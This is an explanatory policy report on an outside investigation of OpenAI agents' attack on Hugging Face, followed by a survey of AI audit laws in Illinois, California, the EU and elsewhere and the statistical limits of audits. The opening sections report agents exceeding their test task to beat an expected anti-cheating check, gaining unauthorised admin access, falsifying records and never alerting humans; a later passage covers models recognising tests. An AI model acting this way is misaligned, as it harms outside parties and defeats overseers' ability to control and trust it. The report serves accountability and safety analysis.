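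OpenAI invited the investigators back for August 5 and 6, and this time they tested whether the transcripts were complete. They took 100 random messages from the board, found 15 about the attack on Hugging Face, and searched their transcripts for the agents that had written them. They found only 3 of the 15 agents (20%). OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found 6. It then checked a sample of around 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity, so the investigators had been working without most of the evidence.

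For the third visit, on August 15 and 16, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. It had picked the earlier ones by looking for signs of the intrusion, but it found the new ones with a simple search for any agent that had used the board in the relevant week. The investigators sampled another 100 messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them and 6 to a likely author, leaving one unexplained. Allowing for gaps within individual transcripts, they estimated they had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

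This check would not reveal an agent that took part in the attack without posting. But it let the investigators base their trust in the data on a measurement, which is much better than relying on a company's assurance that it has handed everything over.

The extra data also changed the findings. The investigators could not piece together the order of events across the larger projects on the board until their third visit. On that visit, they also discovered that agents had falsified parts of some records, though the cases they found were small and obvious.

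### What the public learned

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) notes that people had earlier believed one or two agents were responsible. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly took part.

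The investigators also found that the agents attacked another company largely to defeat a check for cheating that they expected in the test's automated scorer. News reports had said the agents were trying to steal the test's answers, but within hours of setting up the board, they had found a way to generate the answer to any task. Their written reasoning was mostly about how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues understood from OpenAI that it had never set up a check for cheating.

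Agents often wrote that their actions were outside their task, and some raised ethical objections, but this rarely stopped them. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI didn't publish the prompt it had given the agents. But the investigators did describe the instructions, which told each agent to use one specified security flaw and warned that it would fail if it used any other method. Readers can therefore rule out the possibility that OpenAI had simply told the agents to succeed by any means.

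### What only OpenAI has told

OpenAI's report is the main source for what the company knew and when. It describes agents leaving one another notes in a shared software service from May 12. An internal team noticed some of this activity, along with forbidden internet access, around May 26. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, which the staff on call traced to an ExploitGym test, but they advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On July 5, after the service had crashed, staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, made some fixes and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7, and the attack on Hugging Face began within days.

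OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its account is fairly candid, and parts of it are embarrassing, but Wijk and colleagues didn't see it before publication, and their terms didn't allow them to check it. OpenAI says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated key findings, but it retained CrowdStrike to assist its lawyers, not to report to the public.

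These events also expose a weak point in METR's May conclusion, although the agents in July were not strictly a rogue deployment, because OpenAI had started them for an authorised test. METR's reassurance was that agents couldn't hide a large operation from an active investigation. But in June, OpenAI's staff investigated an alert, found agents misusing an internal service, and let the test continue. METR had assessed whether agents could withstand a determined response, which is a separate question from whether a company would make one.

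The public likewise has only OpenAI's word that its remedies will work. These include stricter isolation of test environments, more monitoring of models' chain of thought and a centralised process for handling incidents. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, doubts the monitoring plan because Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, found that AI models analysing the transcripts often missed key details or got things wrong. The worry is reasonable, but the evidence is indirect, because reconstructing a week of activity by 1,200 agents is harder than flagging one agent discussing a break-in.

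### Doubts about the seven answers

Greenblatt's complaint also applies to the investigation. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one), far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, and it produced well over a thousand pages. They spot-checked its work but often had to defer to it. They found several errors, including invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and expect that others remain.

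GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have spotted one. Using it would probably get the lowest grade for "substrate" under Ghanem and Al-Bander's protocol, which marks down auditors who use the same model as the system under audit. Using another company's model might have reduced the risk, but OpenAI would have had to let that company's systems process its confidential records.

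The investigators ran 12 automated searches over the full set of transcripts, each for a different kind of behaviour, but didn't have time to read and use much of the analysis from three of them.

### Control over the text

OpenAI agreed in advance that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, and the investigators had to paraphrase any others they used. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model.

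The published report opens with a statement that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to make a similar attestation. The statement is valuable because readers can see roughly where the gaps are, and OpenAI couldn't secretly remove an important fact unless the investigators went along with it.

OpenAI also commented on successive drafts, and Wijk and colleagues changed the structure, emphasis and tone in response. They admit in a footnote that they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this affected their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions.

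### Were the terms too restrictive?

Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, thinks OpenAI restricted the investigation too much. Kahn reports him saying that the public would be furious if a plane manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way. Kahn makes similar objections, asking why the investigators had only six days and no access to the main model, and why OpenAI hadn't preserved about 10% of the agents' logs. In the last question, Kahn assumes slightly more than the evidence shows. The investigators were missing almost 10% of the activity on the board, but they attribute the gap partly to technical resets during the test and don't know why some of the other transcripts were cut short.

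Common Dreams quotes two other critics, Arnold and Llerena, who say that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the incident did so "at OpenAI’s discretion and with its consent". Hugging Face is a partial exception, since it published its own technical account on July 29, but it could examine only its own side of the attack. Arnold and Llerena want a federal body that can compel companies to hand over documents and testify, like the one that investigates plane crashes in the United States.

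The investigators give a much warmer account. OpenAI invited them back twice, answered their questions during a busy period and went to considerable trouble to assemble the larger dataset. It also raised the limit on their use of its models from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. They believe the exercise "sets an excellent precedent" for outside investigations of misbehaving AI. OpenAI did not have to publish this much detail, as Platformer notes. Reports to the state under California's SB 53 are also confidential, so the public would probably know far less without OpenAI's cooperation.

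The extra access OpenAI gave the investigators did more to address the complaint about data than the complaint about scope. The second and third visits made the answers to the seven questions much more reliable, but none of those questions covered why OpenAI had let the tests continue. OpenAI also decided whether to grant each extension. If it had stopped after the first visit, the investigators would have had an inconclusive draft and no way to demand the missing transcripts.

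The outside reviewers were probably right to accept the terms, since refusing would have left the public with only the two companies' own accounts. But that doesn't make the terms a good model for the next investigation. Another developer could follow the precedent by sharing its records freely, or by limiting outsiders to questions about its agents and still calling the investigation independent.

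| | Frontier Risk Report | Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The risk that agents intentionally cause harm inside four companies | Seven questions about an attack by one company's agents, mostly over one week |
| Access | The most capable internal models, their chain of thought and selected non-public information, plus three weeks inside Anthropic | Six days on site, about 1,300 transcripts, the main message board and nine researchers, but no queries to the main model |
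| Payment | No fee, but free access and tokens | No fee, but about $400,000 in free API credits |
| Control of publication | Each company approved the non-public evidence that METR could disclose, without editorial control | OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms, and the investigators flagged important redactions |
| What a reader may infer | Agents probably couldn't have kept a large rogue deployment going against a determined company, but the company might not have acted | The account of what the agents did is probably sound in outline, but it is no evidence that OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or its remedies will work |

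## What do laws and agreements now require?

OpenAI could limit the Hugging Face investigators to seven questions because no law required it to give them any access. Less than a week before the break-in, Illinois enacted the first US state law requiring the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year, but the requirement doesn't take effect until 2028. Until then, oversight of developers in the United States rests mostly on disclosure laws and a voluntary promise to the White House. The European Union requires audits of large online platforms but lets most makers of high-risk AI assess themselves.

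### Illinois: who must be audited, and by whom

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the state Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the law.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits only of a "large frontier developer". This is a company that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A small laboratory with an equally powerful model wouldn't need an audit. The vendor of the retailer's hiring software wouldn't need one either, since it rents its model from someone else.

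Each large developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first public reports could come long after the duty begins.

The auditor must show competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the findings.

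These rules would stop a developer from hiring a firm that owns its shares, but not from picking the most lenient firm available or dropping one that reports a problem. That is roughly how factories in Gujarat ended up with auditors who made up readings. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a large consulting contract would count. It also has no cooling-off period for auditors who want a job at the developer. The report must, however, list the people who worked on the audit and any conflicts of interest they have.

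The Act's access rules are fairly generous. The auditor gets everything "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the law. The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. The Act doesn't explicitly entitle the auditor to examine a model's weights or test the model, so an auditor who wants to do either will have to argue that it is reasonably necessary.

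### What Illinois will publish

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the rules. If the developer has departed from them in a material way, the report must explain how and why, and include any recommendations. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The report must describe the auditor's methods and the information reviewed, and the lead auditor must sign it.

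Most of what the Act requires matches what Brundage and colleagues want in a report, but it doesn't require a level of assurance or an expiry date. Two auditors could both report substantial compliance, one after three weeks of reading documents and the other after six months of testing. A careful reader might be able to tell the difference from the description of methods, if the developer leaves enough of it in.

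The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may make the redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each kind of redaction as far as it can without revealing the protected information. But the developer decides what to redact, and the auditor doesn't have to confirm that the remaining text is a fair account. The developer may also bind the auditor to confidentiality, so an auditor who thought a redaction misleading might not be free to object in public.

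The state doesn't automatically see more than the public. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency receive a redacted copy, and the Act entitles them to ask only for a version "with redactions". An enforcer would therefore have to decide whether to sue a developer based on a report that the developer had redacted. Another clause exempts any unredacted copy the two offices hold from public records requests, so legislators apparently expected that the offices might sometimes get one.

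### An audit of promises

Under SB 315, the auditor assesses whether a developer has complied with Section 10 of the Act, not whether its models are safe. Section 10 requires each large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework describes how the company measures dangerous capabilities, when it adds safeguards, how it protects model weights and how it manages risks from models used only internally. The Act lists these topics but sets almost no minimum standard for any of them.

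Suppose a developer promises in its framework to apply stronger safeguards to any model that correctly answers more than 60% of a set of questions about making pathogens. A new model scores 55%, and the company releases it without the stronger safeguards. The auditor confirms that the company ran the test, recorded the score correctly and got the right signatures. The company has complied, even if a model scoring 55% could already help someone make a weapon. If the next model scores 65%, the company could still comply by raising the threshold to 70% and publishing the change with a justification within 30 days.

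The same problem would arise if staff again investigated a security alert and let the test continue, as they did at OpenAI in June 2026. The auditor could report a breach if the company's framework required staff to stop a test after such an alert, but might have nothing to report if the framework left the decision to the staff on call.

The audit is still useful, because a company that changed its threshold would have to do so publicly, and outsiders could criticise its reason. Section 10 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. An auditor checking compliance with that rule would have to examine whether the evidence supports the company's public statements, which is much closer to assessing safety. It is hard to predict how many auditors will interpret their duty that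 broadly.

The Act limits the audit to the developer's compliance with Section 10, though Levi and colleagues describe it as covering the whole Act. The rules on reporting incidents to the state and protecting whistleblowers are in other sections. An auditor might therefore check the developer's internal procedure for handling incidents, which belongs in the framework, without checking that the developer reported every incident to the state.

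### Penalties in Illinois

Only the Attorney General can sue under the Act, and can seek up to $1 million for a developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include skipping the audit, failing to publish a compliant document and failing to follow the developer's own framework.

These penalties are small for the companies concerned. A company that just qualified with revenue of $500 million would pay at most 0.2% of that for a first violation. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, the largest possible penalty for skipping the first audit is about the price of an audit that gives moderate assurance. Embarrassment and the higher penalty for a second violation will probably matter more than the first penalty.

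A developer that ignores the Illinois law will be easier to notice than an employer that ignores New York City's Local Law 144. Each employer in New York City decides for itself whether its software is covered, so a missing audit doesn't show that an employer broke the law. In Illinois, coverage depends on computing power and revenue, which are harder to dispute. From January 2027, large developers must also file a yearly disclosure statement with the state, which will publish a list of the companies that have filed. Anyone can then check whether each company on the list has posted an audit.

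### Disclosure without audits in California and New York

Illinois's frontier AI law closely follows the definitions and structure of California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Those two earlier laws make large developers publish safety information and report serious incidents. Illinois adds an audit requirement, which neither of them has. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this addition as part of a wider shift away from relying on documents that developers write about themselves.

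California's SB 53 requires a developer to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks. A developer that used none can comply by reporting that. The state can penalize a developer for breaking its own published framework, but it would usually need a whistleblower, an incident or a state investigation to discover the violation.

California could still add an audit requirement. SB 53 directs the state's technology department to recommend updates to the law every year (Governor of California, 2025). In Illinois, SB 315 reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state, so a city such as Chicago couldn't require a tougher audit of its own.

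### California and Virginia start with the auditors

In September 2026, California passed two laws about AI auditors, neither of which requires anyone to hire one. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text of the first. By January 1, 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must work out how to designate "independent verification organizations", meaning auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider the auditors' technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess, and decide when to suspend or end a designation. Working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will advise it.

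A designated auditor may charge the company it assesses a market rate, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. Each auditor must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding. That would make it easier to see if an auditor was gradually becoming dependent on one large client.

The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or carry out a "covered" AI audit from that date without registering. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a test of whether a chatbot gives good medical advice might not count. Members of the public can report a registered auditor's misconduct, and the agency can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the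 Attorney General.

AB 1405 is stricter about conflicts of interest than the Illinois law in one respect, because it bars auditors from seeking, negotiating or accepting a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version would also have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, and from auditing anyone who had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final version replaced these fixed periods with a general ban on interests that could reasonably be expected to impair independence. This keeps more of the few qualified people available, but it also lets auditors start negotiating for a job with the company as soon as they finish the report.

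Virginia's HB 797 requires a legislative commission to study licensing AI auditors and recommend a law, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition, which campaigned for several of these measures, expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027. The coalition's list of audit measures enacted in 2026 doesn't include the Assure Act, another Californian proposal.

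Illinois developers must start hiring auditors on the day California's criteria are due, a year before California's register has to open. So for at least the first year, each Illinois developer will largely decide for itself which auditors are competent, unless the Attorney General objects.

### Federal proposals and the White House accord

Congress hasn't passed an audit requirement for frontier developers. *The Great American AI Act*, from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, is the discussion draft for the GAAIA proposal mentioned earlier. Its definitions refer to a model's "catastrophic risks". But at the end of September, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Congress was at an impasse and that President Trump still opposed federal legislation.

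A federal rule could eventually replace much of Illinois's SB 315. The state law lets a developer comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, if the federal requirements for incident reporting and independent audits are at least substantially equivalent. A weak federal rule would not qualify, though Congress could still override the state law.

On September 29, Trump signed a voluntary accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI. The accord promises "robust internal controls", an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work, and a committee of each company's board to evaluate the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). It also states that it might make sense to turn these steps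 into law over time. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* gives the White House's account of the deadlines. By December 31, 2026, each company is to set up an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

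Stan (2026) points out in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company that signs a contract on 31 December will have met the hiring deadline, whatever the contract covers. There is no penalty for missing that deadline, and no deadline has been announced for publishing the auditor's findings.

The deadlines also come in an odd order, because each company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs any standards for the auditor to apply. The auditor could use that time to point out gaps in the draft, but an auditor who has helped design the controls will find it awkward to report later that they don't work. The companies write the standards themselves. The White House described controls over "critical areas" that should keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. That priority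 is understandable after the attack on Hugging Face, but an audit of those controls might not cover help with biological weapons or the theft of a model.

The accord's main advantage is speed. If the companies keep their word, all six will have an auditor a year before Illinois requires one. Illinois and California could then learn from the auditors' early mistakes and write better rules. Outsiders can learn from those mistakes only if the companies publish what their auditors did.

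### The European Union's platform audits

The EU has required yearly audits of large technology companies for longer than any other jurisdiction. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires them for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Auditors check whether the company meets its duties under the Act, such as explaining why it removed a post, and assessing and reducing risks to society, including those from its recommendation algorithms. They also check whether the company has kept any promises it made under EU codes of conduct.

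The platform chooses and pays the auditor, as in Illinois, but the conflict-of-interest rules are stricter. The auditor can't have provided other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months and must agree not to provide any for the next 12. No firm may audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and fees can't depend on the result. The platform must answer the auditor's questions and provide access to its data and premises.

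The follow-up requirements are also stronger. If the auditor's opinion isn't fully positive, the platform has a month to report how it will carry out the recommendations, or to justify not doing so and describe what it has done instead. It must publish the audit report and this response within three months of receiving the report, though it can remove confidential information.

Platforms published the first reports in late 2024, many of them written by large accounting firms. Auditors gave each duty a verdict of positive, positive with comments or negative, and one negative verdict made the overall opinion negative. Several platforms received a negative opinion. Auditors paid by the company they audit will therefore report breaches, at least where a law makes them examine duties one by one. But a negative overall opinion can mean anything from one late notice to a serious failure to protect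 users, so readers have to look at the individual verdicts.

Some auditors reached no verdict on duties that the European Commission was already investigating. That may have been prudent, but it left gaps where readers most wanted answers. The duty to reduce risks is also hard to audit. An auditor can easily check whether a platform has an archive of its advertisements, but there is no agreed measure of whether it has done enough to protect teenagers from harmful videos.

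Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, came from an investigation opened before the first audits were due. The audits have added to the public record, but the EU still needed a regulator that could demand evidence itself.

### Where the AI Act lets companies assess themselves

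Hiring software counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, but its maker doesn't need an outside auditor. Under Article 43, the maker checks its own quality management and technical documents against the Act's requirements and declares that the product conforms. The same applies to most other uses on the Act's high-risk list, including credit scoring and exam marking. An outside body must assess some biometric systems, such as facial recognition, when the maker hasn't fully applied the recognised technical standards. It may also have to assess AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices.

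So the vendor of the retailer's software could sell it across the EU after doing its own assessment, while New York City would require an independent bias audit of the same product. On paper, the EU's requirements are much broader, since they include data quality, accuracy, human oversight and record-keeping, whereas New York's auditor calculates little beyond impact ratios. It isn't obvious whether a narrow check by an outsider is better for an applicant than a broad one by the company that made the software.

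An EU amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, including both European checks, to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them and reduce "systemic" risks, and can show compliance by following a code of practice published in July 2025. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test its model, unless the model is similar to or safer than one already shown to be safe, or the developer can't find a suitable evaluator after an early search. In the second case, the developer must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The evaluators test the model and don't audit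 the company, so they may find that a model can help with a cyberattack without checking whether managers followed the company's own rules in releasing it. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but the duties to evaluate models and reduce systemic risks still apply to it.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | Binding? | Criteria | Who chooses and pays | Access | Publication | Sanction |
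|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, from 2028 | Section 10, including the company's own framework | The company | Materials reasonably necessary | Redacted report within 30 days | $1 million, then $3 million per violation, at most |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | On auditors only | State standards, due by 2028 | The company, if it wants an audit | Left to the contract | Report goes to the company | Auditor can lose designation or registration |
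| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Yes, but no audit | Disclosure rules and the company's own framework | No auditor | None | The company's own safety documents | Up to $1 million under SB 53 |
| White House accord | No | The company's own controls | The company | No terms announced | No terms announced | None |
| EU Digital Services Act | Yes | Legal duties and code commitments | The platform | Data, premises and answers to questions | Within three months, with redactions | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
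| EU AI Act, hiring software | Yes, from December 2027 | The Act's high-risk requirements | No outside auditor | None | No audit report | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU general-purpose AI code | Voluntary route to meeting binding duties | The code and the developer's own risk framework | The developer | Enough to evaluate the model | Report to the EU's AI Office, with a public summary where needed | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaching the Act |

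In every regime with an outside auditor or evaluator, the company being examined chooses its own examiner. None has someone outside the company assign the auditor, as the Gujarat trial did.

### Should audits be compulsory?

When audits are voluntary, the companies that most need one can refuse, and the others can limit what the auditor examines. A careful developer also pays for scrutiny that its competitors avoid. A legal duty removes that disadvantage and stops a company from cancelling the audit when the early findings look bad. Cost is a weak objection for companies this large, since Brundage and colleagues' estimates put a limited audit at about 0.1% of the revenue at which the Illinois duty begins.

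The best objection to the Illinois law is that it may have come too early. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, argue that it describes a profession that doesn't exist. The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but those come from accounting. They cover how to collect and weigh evidence, not how to judge whether a model's safeguards are adequate, so a firm could meet them and still have little idea what to look for at a frontier developer.

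Supporters can answer that nobody will build an AI auditing profession without customers, and that 18 months' notice gives firms a reason to start hiring. That seems right, though it means the first reports will probably be weak and the public should treat them as weak. It would help if Illinois required each report to state its level of assurance.

Compulsory audits could also become more common without getting better. If ten states copied Illinois with slightly different rules, developers would pay for ten reports on much the same documents, and the few people able to examine a model in depth might spend their time filling in forms. To limit this duplication, SB 813 directs the agency to accept work done for similar requirements where it can. A developer might also use a compulsory compliance audit as a reason to turn down a more thorough voluntary review like METR's. There is no evidence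 of that yet, but legislators could reduce the risk by making companies disclose which reviewers they have refused.

Some critics would focus on measures other than audits. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, wants "robust legal liability" and regulation that changes the race between developers. A developer that expected to pay for the harm it caused would have a reason to commission an honest audit. But lawsuits come after the harm, and a company may not be able to pay for a catastrophe, so liability doesn't remove the need for audits.

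### Should an audit protect a company in court?

Legislators could reward companies for an audit instead of requiring one, as California considered doing. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes an earlier version of the bill under which certification might have protected developers in lawsuits over certified models. Supporters of the bill could reasonably argue that this protection would attract companies that would otherwise avoid auditors, and that developers who had met a demanding standard deserved some legal certainty.

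The protection would be only as good as the audit behind it. Suppose a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, and patients sue the developer. The developer presents an audit certificate, but the auditor only checked how the developer guards its model weights and trains its staff, and never tested whether the model would help with an attack. If the certificate created a presumption that the developer had been careful, the patients would have to disprove it, probably without having seen the auditor's notes. The developer would also have chosen and paid the auditor, and both would know how much a favourable result could help in court.

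The final version of SB 813 is more modest. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, whether an audit met the state's standards is relevant but not conclusive. The developer in the hospital case could show the court its audit, and the patients could reply that the audit had covered the wrong risk. Illinois's SB 315 gives developers no special protection either, since it leaves their duties under other laws unchanged.

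A stronger legal shield might be defensible if it covered only the risks the auditor had tested, applied only when someone other than the developer had appointed the auditor, and lapsed when the developer changed the model. Few audits of frontier developers could meet those conditions today, so California lost little by dropping the idea.

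## Why can a favourable audit report fail to show that a system is safe?

A system can still hurt people after an independent auditor has tested it carefully, found nothing wrong and reported this accurately. The auditor sees only a small sample of what the system does, at one point in time, and the system may behave differently for an auditor than for everyone else. The audit may also have addressed a narrower question than the report's readers think.

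### Rare failures

Suppose an auditor asks a medical chatbot 3,000 questions and none of the answers is dangerous. If the chatbot gives a dangerous answer with probability p, and the tests are independent, the chance of n safe answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high failure rate would make such a run very unlikely. Setting the chance at 5%, the usual cut-off, gives an upper bound on p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

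Statisticians call this the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. For 3,000 tests with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1%. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of uses to get the expected number of failures. At ten million uses a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 dangerous answers daily.

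| Tests with no failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day still possible at ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

These are upper limits, so the chatbot may never give a dangerous answer. But an auditor would need 30 million clean tests to rule out more than one dangerous answer a day.

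A clean test result is stronger evidence about common failures than about rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, illustrates this with AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. Suppose a reader thinks a model is equally likely to comply with 1% or 0.5% of harmful requests. If the model refuses all 520, the reader should lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates were 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result should lower it only to about 44%. Kaur concludes that current test sets are large enough for frequent kinds of harm but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones, which are a major focus of audits of frontier developers.

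Skilled attackers can learn more from fewer tests. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a red team would succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If the team fails against a system, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. At a harm rate of 0.1%, it would take about 4,400 ordinary test prompts to match that. However, these success rates are invented. To estimate the real ones, an auditor would have to test the same team on systems already known to be safe or unsafe, and for catastrophic risks it is hard to know which systems those are.

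### Making a small test go further

The rule of three also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If the auditor wrote 30 questions and reworded each of them 100 times, the 3,000 tests might provide little more evidence than 30 independent ones, and the bound would be closer to 10% than 0.1%. If every question was in fluent English, the result might not apply to a frightened parent typing in a second language.

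Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, offer a partial solution to the problem of scale. A model that refuses a harmful request once might comply if someone sent it a thousand times. The researchers estimated this small probability for each request in a test set and found that the largest of these probabilities grew predictably as they added requests, which let them extrapolate from a small set to a much larger one. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. That is a wide margin, but it is much better than treating 900 refusals as proof that nobody will succeed. The method still assumes that the test requests come from the same mix as the real ones.

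OpenAI has tried to avoid that assumption by replaying real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took users' conversations with an existing model, removed personal details, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers compared the resulting forecasts with what happened after release, across several models in the GPT-5 series. Where the rate of producing forbidden content had changed by at least half, the replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a standard set of difficult prompts.

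Some forecasts were badly wrong. For GPT-5.4, the replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies of "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the replay system and the live product. They also acknowledge that a replay of one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million.

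Outside auditors rarely have a company's conversation logs, but they could try the method on public chats, with less accurate results. When the researchers replayed WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

### The system changes after the audit

A developer can change a model, its instructions or its filters without telling anyone. Suppose the medical chatbot's users complain that it refuses too many harmless questions, and the company relaxes the filter a week after the audit. The report is still accurate about the old version, but the auditors haven't tested the new one. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks".

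Audit standards can also go out of date. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) points out that in less than a year ChatGPT moved to a new underlying model, began accepting images and gained the ability to create them. A standard written for the original text-only product would have missed much of what the later one could do. The risks can also change while the model stays the same. In early 2023, people outside OpenAI built AutoGPT, which used the company's models to carry out multi-step plans. According to Manheim and colleagues, this use was not foreseen or tested for in any internal audit.

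New York City's hiring law already requires audits to be repeated every year, but the software can change at any time between them. The expiry conditions described earlier would work better, provided someone outside the company can tell when the software has changed. To check for changes, an auditor could run the same few hundred questions through the public product every week. The company might learn to recognise those questions, so the auditor would have to keep replacing some of them.

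Continuous audits by people inside the company could cover much more, and OpenAI's agreements with outside assessors in November 2026 are an early attempt at them. But the auditors may come to like the people they audit. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, have Friday drinks with the staff, and find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture".

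### Models that recognise a test

A model may notice that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In 2025, evaluators tested whether Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would flatter people about their political views. According to Fortune (2025), the model replied, "I think you’re testing me", and asked them to be honest about their intentions.

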